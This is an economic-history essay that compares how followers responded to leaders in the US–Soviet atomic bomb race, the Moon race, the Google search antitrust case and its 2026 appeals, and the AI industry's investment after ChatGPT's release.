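In the races for the atomic bomb and the Moon, the competitors were governments, which wanted security and prestige rather than profit. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its bomb programme after American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and it tested its first bomb four years later. It kept its Moon landing programme going for about five years after American astronauts landed in July 1969, then dropped it without landing anyone.

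### The German bomb that the United States feared

Germany was the first rival to worry the US. Chemists there had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists in several countries soon saw that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says four countries made a decision about the bomb during the war. The US and Britain decided to build one, the Soviet Union set up a small project, and Germany decided not to go ahead.

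American scientists didn't know about the German decision. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme, so he assumed that German physicists were as good as his own and might have started earlier. The warning also helped his case for speeding up the American project, though he seems to have believed it.

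At around the same time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take an immense effort and that the Americans were very unlikely to manage it either. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, Heisenberg named so small a sum that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. After Germany surrendered, Britain interned the leading German physicists in a country house. Bernstein and Cassidy report that the physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard the news from Hiroshima, so Germany's limited investment did not come from a belief that it was losing.

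Evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb built up slowly. In August 1943, the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project still thought Germany might have a usable bomb first if the war went on too long, according to Makhijani. By the end of that year, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no progress. Its agents could easily keep track of Heisenberg, and they saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he still considered the question open because Germany had enough uranium and its scientists had shown an early interest.

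In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team called Alsos captured documents in Strasbourg. According to the U.S. Army, the team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. He was less certain at the time, and Groves seems to have had doubts until the Allies captured the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945. In patent race models, a firm usually sees its rival's moves after a short lag, but Groves needed almost three years to be sure of a decision Germany had made in 1942.

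### Why the Manhattan Project continued

In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat describes leaving the project because Germany was no longer a threat. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come with the British team to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, to prevent a Nazi victory. By late 1944 he had concluded that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans could not have built a bomb first. He also remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

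Rotblat wrote this account four decades later, when he was a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons, so he may have remembered his reasons as simpler than they were. But his departure shows that people inside the project could see at the time that stopping was an option. According to CERN Courier, few others at Los Alamos questioned the work, even though they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

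When Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed, they most often said they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or worried that leaving would damage their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues had little chance to consider them.

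The US government had reasons to build the bomb besides beating Germany to it. It was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. By the end of 1944, it had built most of the factories it needed, so the remaining cost was small compared with what it had spent. Unlike the leader in a patent race whose rival has quit, the government had no reason to slow down, since every extra month of war killed more people and cost more money whether or not Germany was trying to build a bomb.

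### What the Soviet Union knew before Hiroshima

Soviet leaders learned early that an atomic bomb might be possible. In October 1941, an agent in London sent Moscow a secret report in which British physicists concluded that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb and that Britain could make one in two or three years. Soviet leaders did not act on the report. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the information was a trap.

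Nearly a year later, the State Committee of Defence told the Academy of Sciences to resume its research and report on whether a bomb was feasible (*On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, 1942). Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist, took charge. According to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), his laboratory had only 74 employees in April 1944, including 25 scientists. A year later, the country's uranium mines employed 565 people, and donkeys and camels carried the ore out of the mountains.

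Kurchatov knew that the Soviet atomic project was far behind. In September 1944, after reading about 3,000 pages of new intelligence, he wrote to Beria that foreign countries had concentrated scientists and engineers on the problem on an unprecedented scale, and that the Soviet position was "completely unsatisfactory" (letter reproduced in Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, 2025). Beria took over the project that December, and it began to move faster.

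Even so, the Soviet project remained small. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the whole project had perhaps 1,000 people in early 1945, about as many as the German one. In May, after the war with Germany ended, Beria and Kurchatov asked for another 400 people for the laboratory. The Soviet Union knew that the Americans were ahead, but this had not led it to quit or to build the industry that a bomb required.

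### How Hiroshima changed the Soviet programme

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) issued a decree, signed by Stalin, that put Beria in charge of a Special Committee with authority over all atomic work. A new directorate would run the laboratories and factories, and no other organisation could interfere with it or ask what it was doing. The Special Committee was also to find uranium at home and abroad, and Beria was to gather more intelligence about foreign bombs.

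At a meeting in January 1946, Stalin told Igor Kurchatov that small-scale work was not worth the time, that he should work "on a Russian scale", and that he did not need to look for the cheapest methods (Kurchatov, 1946, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). Stalin also promised scientists better living conditions, including country houses and cars, at a time when much of the country was in ruins.

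By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet atomic project. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected for it or mined it in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, many of them prisoners, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and nuclear plants.

Hiroshima could have caused this expansion by proving that a bomb worked or by making the Soviet Union feel that it needed one. Shamberg emphasises the second. Stalin had known about the American project and its first test in July, but the use of the bomb in war made a much greater impression on him. He expected American leaders to use the bomb to threaten the Soviet Union and impose their will on world politics.

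A leader's success usually raises a rival's chance of success but reduces what the rival stands to gain. The American bomb raised the Soviet Union's chance of building its own, and it probably also increased the gain from doing so, because it didn't reduce the security that a Soviet bomb could provide and it gave Stalin a new danger to protect against.

The bombing of Hiroshima both proved to Soviet leaders that an atomic bomb worked and gave them reason to fear one, so the effects of proof and fear are difficult to separate. Fear must have mattered a great deal, since Kurchatov and his colleagues already believed that a bomb was possible. But Stalin and Beria were not physicists, and Beria had been suspicious of the early intelligence. The bombing was much harder to dismiss as a trick, and it justified spending on factories that would have been useless if the scientists were wrong.

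The end of the war also freed people and materials, but that alone doesn't explain the expansion. Germany had surrendered in May, and Beria's request that month was modest. Japan's surrender in August freed additional resources, but fighting Germany had been by far the larger burden.

### What spies gave the Soviet Union and what it had to build itself

Soviet physicists learned much of how to make a bomb through espionage, not from the public proof that one could be made. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the US later dropped on Nagasaki. According to Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, the leaders of the Soviet project decided in 1946 to copy the American designs as closely as possible.

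Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told The Independent that his team had been working on its own design but chose the American one because it had already passed a test. Espionage and proof helped each other most in this choice, because the explosions showed that some bomb worked and the stolen plans showed which design to build. Without the explosions, the plans might have contained a fatal mistake or come from a double agent, and the Soviet Union would have had no proof that they worked.

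The plans also let the Soviet Union do several jobs at once. Goncharov and his co-authors attribute the short deadlines of June 1946 to the plans. The government ordered engineers that month to design the bomb while workers were still setting up the laboratories. Soviet scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, because they could not risk a mistake in somebody else's data causing a test to fail.

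Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union depend partly on their source. Kovalchuk and her co-authors, writing for the institute that Kurchatov founded, estimate that it saved about a year. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists produced the bomb. Both accounts come from people with a reason to emphasise the physicists' work, and former spies had a reason to emphasise their own. Holloway, who has less at stake, thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without intelligence, but more slowly. Two Soviet physicists had already calculated in 1941 that about 10 kilograms of uranium would be enough for a bomb.

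The Soviet bomb project also needed uranium, which spies could not supply. In August 1945, Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough. A search team in Germany had found about 100 tons of uranium oxide, and Kurchatov reportedly said it saved him a year in building his first reactor. In 1946, prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

Groves had tried to prevent this. He ordered the bombing of a German uranium plant, and American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area about to become part of the Soviet zone. In December 1945, he claimed that the US controlled 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel. Buying up a scarce input is one way for a leader to keep rivals out, and it would have worked if uranium had been as rare as Groves believed. But governments found uranium in many more places once they were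 willing to pay for large searches.

American policy assumed that the Soviet Union was roughly a decade away from a usable bomb. Kurchatov started the first Soviet reactor on 25 December 1946. The government wanted a plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948, but the test took place on 29 August 1949, about 20 months late. A delay that long could have ended a less important project, but there is no sign that Stalin considered stopping this one.

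### How the Soviet Union fell behind in the race to the Moon

The US chose a Moon landing partly because it was a race it could win. On 20 April 1961, eight days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his vice-president which space projects offered a chance of beating the Soviets. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun replied that the US had an "excellent chance" of landing people on the Moon first. A landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as those the Soviet Union had. Both countries would have to build something new, so the existing Soviet lead would count for much less and the US would have a chance to leapfrog its rival.

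Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, but the Soviet leadership did not approve a landing programme until August 1964. It planned to land one cosmonaut using a giant rocket called the N1. The programme was also less unified than the atomic project. Sergei Korolev's design bureau was developing the landing, while a competing bureau worked on a separate mission to fly around the Moon. Korolev had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet engine designer, over which fuels to use, so he turned to a bureau with little experience of rocket engines. Its engines were so small that the N1's first stage needed 30. Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over.

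To save time and money, the engineers did not build a stand for firing the entire first stage on the ground, so they had to find out in flight whether its 30 engines could work together.

| N1 launch | Time before failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | about 70 seconds | A fire led the control system to shut down the engines |
| 3 July 1969 | a few seconds | The rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad |
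| 27 June 1971 | about 50 seconds | The rocket rolled out of control |
| 23 November 1972 | about 107 seconds | The first stage broke up shortly before it was due to separate |

The second N1 exploded and badly damaged its launch site less than two weeks before Apollo 11 left for the Moon. When Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, the Soviet Union had no working rocket that could put a crew on the surface.

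### Whether it was the lost prize or the failed rocket

The Soviet Union could not land first because its Moon rocket, the N1, was not ready. It had lost two N1s before Apollo 11, and even a successful flight in July 1969 would have been only an early test. The American landing came after those failures and so cannot have caused them, although the effort to keep up with the Americans may have encouraged the engineers to skip ground tests.

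The end of the programme is harder to explain. The Soviet Union continued after July 1969, which suggests that being first was not its only goal. It launched two more N1s, and its lunar lander worked in three uncrewed tests in Earth orbit, the last in August 1971. Engineers also planned a more ambitious mission that would keep cosmonauts on the Moon for longer than the Apollo crews. That would have been a new first, but each landing required two N1 launches. Even if each launch had a 70% chance of success, the chance that both would succeed was only 49%.

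In May 1974, the government replaced Mishin with Glushko, who suspended work on the N1. It was formally cancelled in 1976. Engineers had been preparing another launch for later in 1974, with better engines that they could test on the ground before flight. The engines were good enough that an American company bought dozens in the 1990s, and some helped launch cargo to the International Space Station, though another probably caused an explosion in 2014. Two rockets were almost ready, so one more test would have cost little. A government that still badly wanted a landing would probably have paid for it.

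One more test would not have put anyone on the Moon, though, and Glushko had his own reasons to stop. He had opposed Korolev's choice of engines for over a decade and wanted to build a different family of rockets. A director without that history might have launched the remaining N1s. But Glushko could abandon the project only because the country's leaders let him, and they had much less reason to keep it going than Stalin had with the bomb project.

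The separate Soviet mission to fly around the Moon is a better test of the two explanations because it did not depend on the N1. Apollo 8 carried three Americans around the Moon in December 1968. In August 1969, an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft, Zond 7, made a similar trip and returned safely, but Soviet leaders chose never to send a crew. Safety may have played a part, because the Proton rocket that launched Zond 7 had failed several times. Still, the spacecraft came closest to being ready after the Americans had already made the trip.

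The record therefore supports both explanations, at different stages. Technical failure prevented the Soviet Union from reaching the Moon first, and because coming second was worth less, the government was then less willing to keep funding the rocket until it worked. The Soviet bomb project also had serious technical problems and missed its deadline, but the government responded by giving it whatever it needed.

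### What second place was worth

A country with an atomic bomb can threaten to retaliate even if a rival tested one first. The Soviet Union was at a disadvantage during the four years when only the US had the bomb, but its own bomb was still valuable in 1949, and its arsenal became more valuable as it grew. Britain, France and China followed with their first tests in 1952, 1960 and 1964. Each had to pay for its own programme and apparently thought a late bomb was worth the expense.

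A second Moon landing was worth much less than the first. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA, the American space agency, that he was "not that interested in space". He wanted to beat the Soviets. Once the US had done so, it lost interest in further landings. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972. If further landings were worth so little to the US, which already had a working rocket, they were worth even less to the Soviet Union, which still had to fix its own.

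Prestige does not always go only to the winner. In protein research, losing teams were cited too. A second team can confirm a result or add details that other scientists need. Soviet scientists could also have learned from a crewed landing, but science was not the main reason to fund one, and robots could collect some of the same information. A Soviet probe brought back lunar soil in September 1970, and another delivered a remote-controlled rover two months later.

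The Soviet Union also had a better use for its engineers in building space stations. It launched the first, Salyut 1, in April 1971, and stations became the main goal of its crewed programme. Johnson & Johnson made a similar choice when it left the crowded hepatitis C market to work on hepatitis B. Secrecy made the Soviet change less embarrassing, because officials had never announced the landing programme and could claim for two decades that they had not been racing to the Moon.

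An ally can give some states enough security that they see less need for a bomb of their own. South Korea is a well-documented example. In 1970, the US announced that it would withdraw about 20,000 of its troops. President Park Chung-hee, who no longer trusted American protection, started a secret nuclear weapons programme and negotiated to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. When American officials discovered his plans in the mid-1970s, they put pressure on France and warned South Korea that it was endangering the alliance. South Korea ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the French plant in early 1976. The US promise of protection made a Korean bomb less valuable, and the threat to withdraw that promise gave South Korea more to lose by building one. But a guarantee discourages a follower only while the follower believes it,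 and Park had started the programme because he doubted the American one.

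## Google Search and its rivals' reasons to invest

Stalin could keep paying for a bomb whatever it cost, but a company that falls behind in web search needs to expect revenue from its spending. For years, Google's rivals had little reason to expect it. In October 2020, the US government and 11 states sued Google over its contracts with phone makers, mobile networks and browser developers. The case led a court to examine whether Google had weakened its rivals' reasons to invest.

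Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that "Google is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly." American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but Google broke the law by using exclusive contracts to protect its monopoly.

### How default placement lowers a rival's return

A phone or browser uses its default search engine unless the user changes the setting. Most people never do, so the company with the default gets most of the queries.

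Users' queries help Google improve its results. A search engine records which results people click, which ones they quickly leave, and which searches they reword, then uses these records to rank results for the next person. The records are especially valuable for unusual searches. Google handles about 15 times as many American queries as Microsoft's Bing, so a question that Google's users ask 30 times might reach Bing only twice, giving Bing little evidence of which page is best.

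More queries also attract more advertisers, who bid against each other for space beside the results. The leader can use its higher advertising revenue to pay for default placement, which brings in more queries.

A rival outside this loop expects to earn less from the same spending. Suppose a better way of ranking results costs 40 to develop and earns 1 for each percent of the country's searches that a company handles. A company with 90% of searches would earn 90, so it would invest, while a company with 6% would earn only 6 and wouldn't invest, even if its engineers were just as good.

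The smaller company might still invest if the improvement would win it more users. Suppose a new search engine could win half the searches open to it. If every search were open, it would earn 50, more than the cost of 40. If contracts tied up half of all searches, it would stay out because it would earn only 25. Real contracts are less restrictive than this because users can change their settings, but a rival has to persuade them one at a time.

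### What Google paid for placement

Google handled about 80% of American searches in 2009. By 2020 its share was nearly 90%, while Bing's was about 6%. On mobile devices, Google's share was almost 95%. Mehta found that about half of all American searches came through the phones and browsers covered by the disputed contracts. Another 20% came from people who had downloaded Google's Chrome browser. The remaining 30% or so came from places where Google was not the default.

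In 2021, Google paid its partners $26.3 billion under these contracts, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined. Apple received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 for making Google the default search engine in its Safari browser.

Google forecast that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on iPhones and other Apple mobile devices if Apple chose a different default, which suggests why it paid so much. Like the incumbent in the disk drive example, it had a lot of profit to protect.

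### Microsoft, Apple and the investors who stayed away

Mehta concluded that the contracts had kept rivals out of much of the market, denied them the queries they needed to improve, and reduced their incentives to invest. He summarized that ruling in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), his later decision on how to restore competition, writing that the contracts "discouraged investment and entry into the market."

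Microsoft was the only large American company running a full search engine against Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Bing was stuck in a vicious cycle, in which having few users made it harder to attract advertisers and improve. He was prepared to lose up to $15 billion a year to make Bing Apple's default search engine, which shows that Microsoft was still willing to spend heavily on search if doing so brought in users. Without the default, it had much less reason to spend that money on improving mobile results that few people would see.

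Apple was a potential rival with the money and many of the skills to build a search engine, but doing so would have put at risk the income Google paid it. In 2018, Apple estimated that it would lose more than $12 billion over the first five years even if it kept 80% of the searches on its devices. Google's payments raised Apple's outside option in the break-even condition, so a search engine had to earn far more to be worth building.

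Apple had other reasons to stay out. Eddy Cue, who runs its services business, told the court in December 2024 that a search engine would cost billions of dollars and take many years, and that AI was changing search so quickly that the investment would be risky. He also said Apple didn't want to build the advertising business that a search engine would need. The law did not require the government to prove that Apple would have entered without Google's payments, and the evidence does not establish whether it would have.

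Start-ups had trouble raising money for search, and Mehta treated the lack of venture investment as further evidence that the contracts had discouraged entry. Neeva, a rare exception, raised about $78 million, roughly what Google paid for placement on an average day in 2021. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who had run Google's advertising business, co-founded Neeva in 2019 to offer a subscription search engine without adverts.

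Neeva at first relied heavily on Bing's results, then built its own web index and ranking system. It closed its search engine in 2023, and the data company Snowflake bought the business. Its founders said that persuading people to pay had been easier than getting them to try a new search engine, which fits Mehta's account of how defaults protected Google. But they also blamed a worse economic climate, and Neeva was asking people to pay for something they could get free, so it might have failed even if no company could buy default placement.

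### How much a better product explains

Mehta agreed with Google that it had the best search engine. He credited its engineers, its steady innovation and its business decisions, and he accepted that partners such as Apple valued its quality. Google's 80% share in 2009 was an advantage that a court could not simply call unlawful, but he objected to how Google protected that share afterwards.

Google says the quality of its search engine explains its success in the later years too. According to Mediafax's *Google contestă hotărârea unei instanțe din SUA privind monopolul în domeniul căutărilor* (a Romanian report on Google's appeal in May 2026), the company argues that it won through hard work and innovation and that its contracts did not stop device makers from promoting rivals such as Bing. At the trial, Google also argued that Microsoft had invested too little in search and had been slow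 to adapt it to phones.

Google treated the low investment in Bing as the reason Bing was worse, while the government treated it as a result of Bing having so few users. One way to separate these explanations is to look at where Bing was the default. On Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing handled about 80% of searches. Its results were also closer to Google's on desktop, where it had more users, than on phones, where it had very few. This supports the government's explanation, but less strongly than it seems to, because people who prefer Google often install Chrome and stop using Edge.

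Apple's refusal to switch to Bing supports Google's case. Microsoft had offered Apple all of Bing's revenue from the deal, and Cue testified that no price would have been high enough, because he thought Bing's results were worse. Mehta answered that Google's contracts had helped keep Bing worse by denying it users. He also rejected Google's argument that rivals could compete for the contracts, because he found that no other company had a realistic chance of winning Apple's.

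An experiment suggests that defaults matter more than the data they bring in. In 2025, the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues reported that asking American desktop users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only about one percentage point. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third chose to keep it. Many people also kept Bing after the researchers made it their default. Most people seemed to stay with Google out of habit and because they underestimated Bing. The researchers also estimated that giving Bing Google's data would barely change either company's share.

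If that is right, a rival that loses queries to default contracts mainly loses advertising revenue and a chance to show people its product, and the loss of data matters less than Mehta thought. But the experiment covered only desktop computers, where Bing already had more data than on phones. Access to Google's records could make a larger difference on phones, or for a new search engine with no data.

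A leader with no close rival may also have less reason to improve. In 2020, Google studied what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and concluded that it would not lose search revenue. The study shows that fear of losing users to Bing was not what kept Google's search quality high. It isn't evidence that Google slowed down, since the company kept investing.

### What the court ordered in 2025

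By the time Mehta decided what to do about the contracts, millions of people were asking AI chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. The US District Court for the District of Columbia notes that no witness at the first trial had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but that the first witness at the remedies hearing did.

The government wanted Mehta to make Google sell Chrome and stop paying for default placement. In September 2025 he refused both. He said that Google had not used Chrome to impose any unlawful restriction, and that a ban on payments could severely harm the companies that depended on them. He instead banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistants. Google could still pay to be the default, but it could not tie those payments to keeping its products in place for more than a year, or stop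 partners from also offering rival search engines, browsers or AI products.

Mehta also required Google to give competitors parts of its search index and its records of how people use results, but not its advertising data. Google must also sell them search results and adverts, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own systems. A new company could then start attracting users before it had paid for a complete search engine.

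Help like this can backfire if competitors rely on the leader's results instead of building their own. According to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*, a company that wants the data must pass security checks and present a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising. The order lasts six years, so a competitor has that long to replace what it buys from Google.

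The arrival of AI made Mehta more cautious about going further. Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case* quotes him saying that developers were getting "hundreds of billions of dollars in capital" for AI products that threatened traditional search. He thought these companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. If competition was already returning, a ban on payments would do less good and still hurt Google's partners. He said he would reconsider a ban if his other measures did not restore enough competition.

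Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* argues that Judge Mehta gave AI competition too much weight, since no AI company had a customer base close to Google's, and Google was adding AI to its own products. Mehta acknowledged that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, that no rival had taken market share from Google, and that judges are not good at predicting the future. He weighed the known harm of banning payments against competition that might not arrive, so his choice will look much better if AI companies win a large share of searches.

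### The appeals of 2026

Both sides appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the 2024 ruling. Doing so would also cancel the order to share data. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's central claim: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Google submitted its last written argument on 19 October 2026.

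MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July the federal government and the states asked the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states as saying that, without a reversal, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

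The states have a point, because a company that earns more from each search can outbid its rivals even in an open auction. Google has paid Apple 36% of its revenue from searches in Safari. Suppose Google earns 10 cents from a search and a rival earns 5. Google would pay Apple 3.6 cents, so the rival would have to give up 72% of its revenue to match the offer, and more if some users switched back to Google. Holding the auction every year would let a rival bid more often without making a matching bid affordable.

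However, a ban on payments could leave Google better off for a while. Apple might keep Google as the default for free because it thinks Google's results are the best, which would save Google billions of dollars. Apple would then have more reason to build its own search engine or work with an AI company, but that could take years.

The two sides have asked the court to hear them as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also arguing over how to carry out the existing order, and Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has accused the government and the states of demanding more than Mehta intended. Until these disputes are settled, a competitor can't be sure how much of Google's data it will get or how long it can keep using it, so it is risky to base a large investment on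 that data.

### Why investors came back

Investors returned before any court had acted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two years before Mehta ruled against Google, while the disputed contracts were still in force. People could reach ChatGPT through its website, and later its app, so it did not need to be a phone's default search engine. It could also write text and computer code, so its investors could hope to earn money even if Google kept nearly all its searches.

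Some followers failed even after adopting new technology. Neeva added AI-written answers to its search engine in early 2023 and closed a few months later. It still had to persuade people to switch from Google, while ChatGPT could attract people who kept using Google.

Google's lead in search also remained useful in the new market. A chatbot needs a search engine to answer questions about recent events. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results in 2024, but Google refused. In April 2025, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, testified that OpenAI was years away from answering 80% of its users' searches with its own technology. The order to share data could therefore help AI companies more than it helps traditional search engines.

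In May 2025, Cue testified that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time the previous month, which he blamed on AI. Google said that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. For more than a decade, Google's scale and contracts had made it hard for a rival to profit from a better search engine. They protected Google much less against a product that people wanted for other reasons and that could also answer their questions.

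## How rivals responded to ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its main rivals already had similar technology. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern chatbots, in 2017. Google announced its own chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but let few people try it. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta put a language model for scientists online, then withdrew it after three days because it invented facts.

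### Proof that people wanted a chatbot

These companies therefore learned little from ChatGPT about whether a chatbot could work, but much more about how many people wanted one. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023, according to *Old Moats for New Models*, a paper on competition in AI by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj. By November 2023 it had 100 million weekly users.

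ChatGPT made its rivals think the market was much larger than they had assumed, whereas a first product usually leaves less for everyone else. Suppose a company is 80% sure that it can build a chatbot for 40, but expects the product to earn only 30. It would not invest. If a leader's launch then shows that the market is worth 200, the company should invest even if the leader will keep two thirds of it, because an 80% chance of earning the remaining third gives an expected return of about 53.

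### What Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI did next

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, and in December it released Gemini, a new family of models. It also committed up to $2 billion to a competitor, Anthropic, in October, a month after Amazon committed up to $4 billion.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out. It released Claude in March 2023. ChatGPT can't have caused Anthropic to enter the race, but ChatGPT's popularity probably made it easier for Anthropic to raise money.

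Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model in February 2023. In July it released Llama 2, which most companies could use for free. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a large company might give its models away to weaken other large companies. Meta earned its money from advertising, so free models threatened its rivals' sales more than its own.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. The company released its chatbot, Grok, that November and raised about $12 billion in two rounds during 2024. It later became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

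Smaller companies attracted money too. Azoulay and colleagues report that venture capitalists put more than $7.4 billion into generative AI start-ups in the first three quarters of 2023, on top of $14 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the largest technology companies spent

The large companies took longer to increase their capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and computer chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $32 billion in 2023, hardly more than in 2022, and Meta's spending fell. Spending grew later, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025. By April 2026 they planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026).

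Their third-quarter reports put the total for 2026 at $720–740 billion. The spending figures below come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The figures for free cash flow come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and capital projects.

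| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
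| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Microsoft's October forecast was $5 billion lower than its July one. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of data-centre capacity from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply, so the lower forecast did not mean that it had chosen to invest less.

Much of this money has little to do with building frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of its third-quarter total, and the rest included projects such as warehouses. The cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent computers to other businesses, which may use them to run a payroll system or another company's chatbot. None of the four publishes how much it spends on training its own models. Alphabet says that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went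 on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. This doesn't show how much went on training, because the same server can be used both to train models and to answer customers' questions.

Anthropic's figures are more useful because it does little besides develop and sell AI. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It used $2.4 billion of this to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use, which is about 2% of what the four large companies spent on capital projects in the same six months. The comparison is rough because Anthropic rents most of its computers, while the large companies are buying equipment that should last for years. But it suggests that a follower could stay near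 the front in early 2026 for far less than the large companies' total spending implies.

### How often the lead changed hands

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the top place for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. Of the models that followed GPT-4 at the top, OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, for just over three months.

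In some of those changes, a company replaced its own model. Globaia, a group that charts global trends, counted 12 changes between companies in Epoch's data over a longer period. If it used the same scores, at least five of the 17 changes were within a single company. A new model could also take first place by less than the margin of error Epoch gives for each score.

Even 12 changes of lead between companies gave followers good reason to hope they could leapfrog the leader, and in the patent race models that hope keeps followers investing. An AI developer two months behind could see that most leads lasted about that long.

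### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue

A follower can get the top score on a test without earning anything from it, so revenue is better evidence of what followers could still win. Anthropic's figures come from documents it published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI was still private, and most of its figures come from anonymous sources.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Basis |
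|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | $0.6 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, yearly rate at the end of September | close to $50 billion | | Its finance chief, in an interview |
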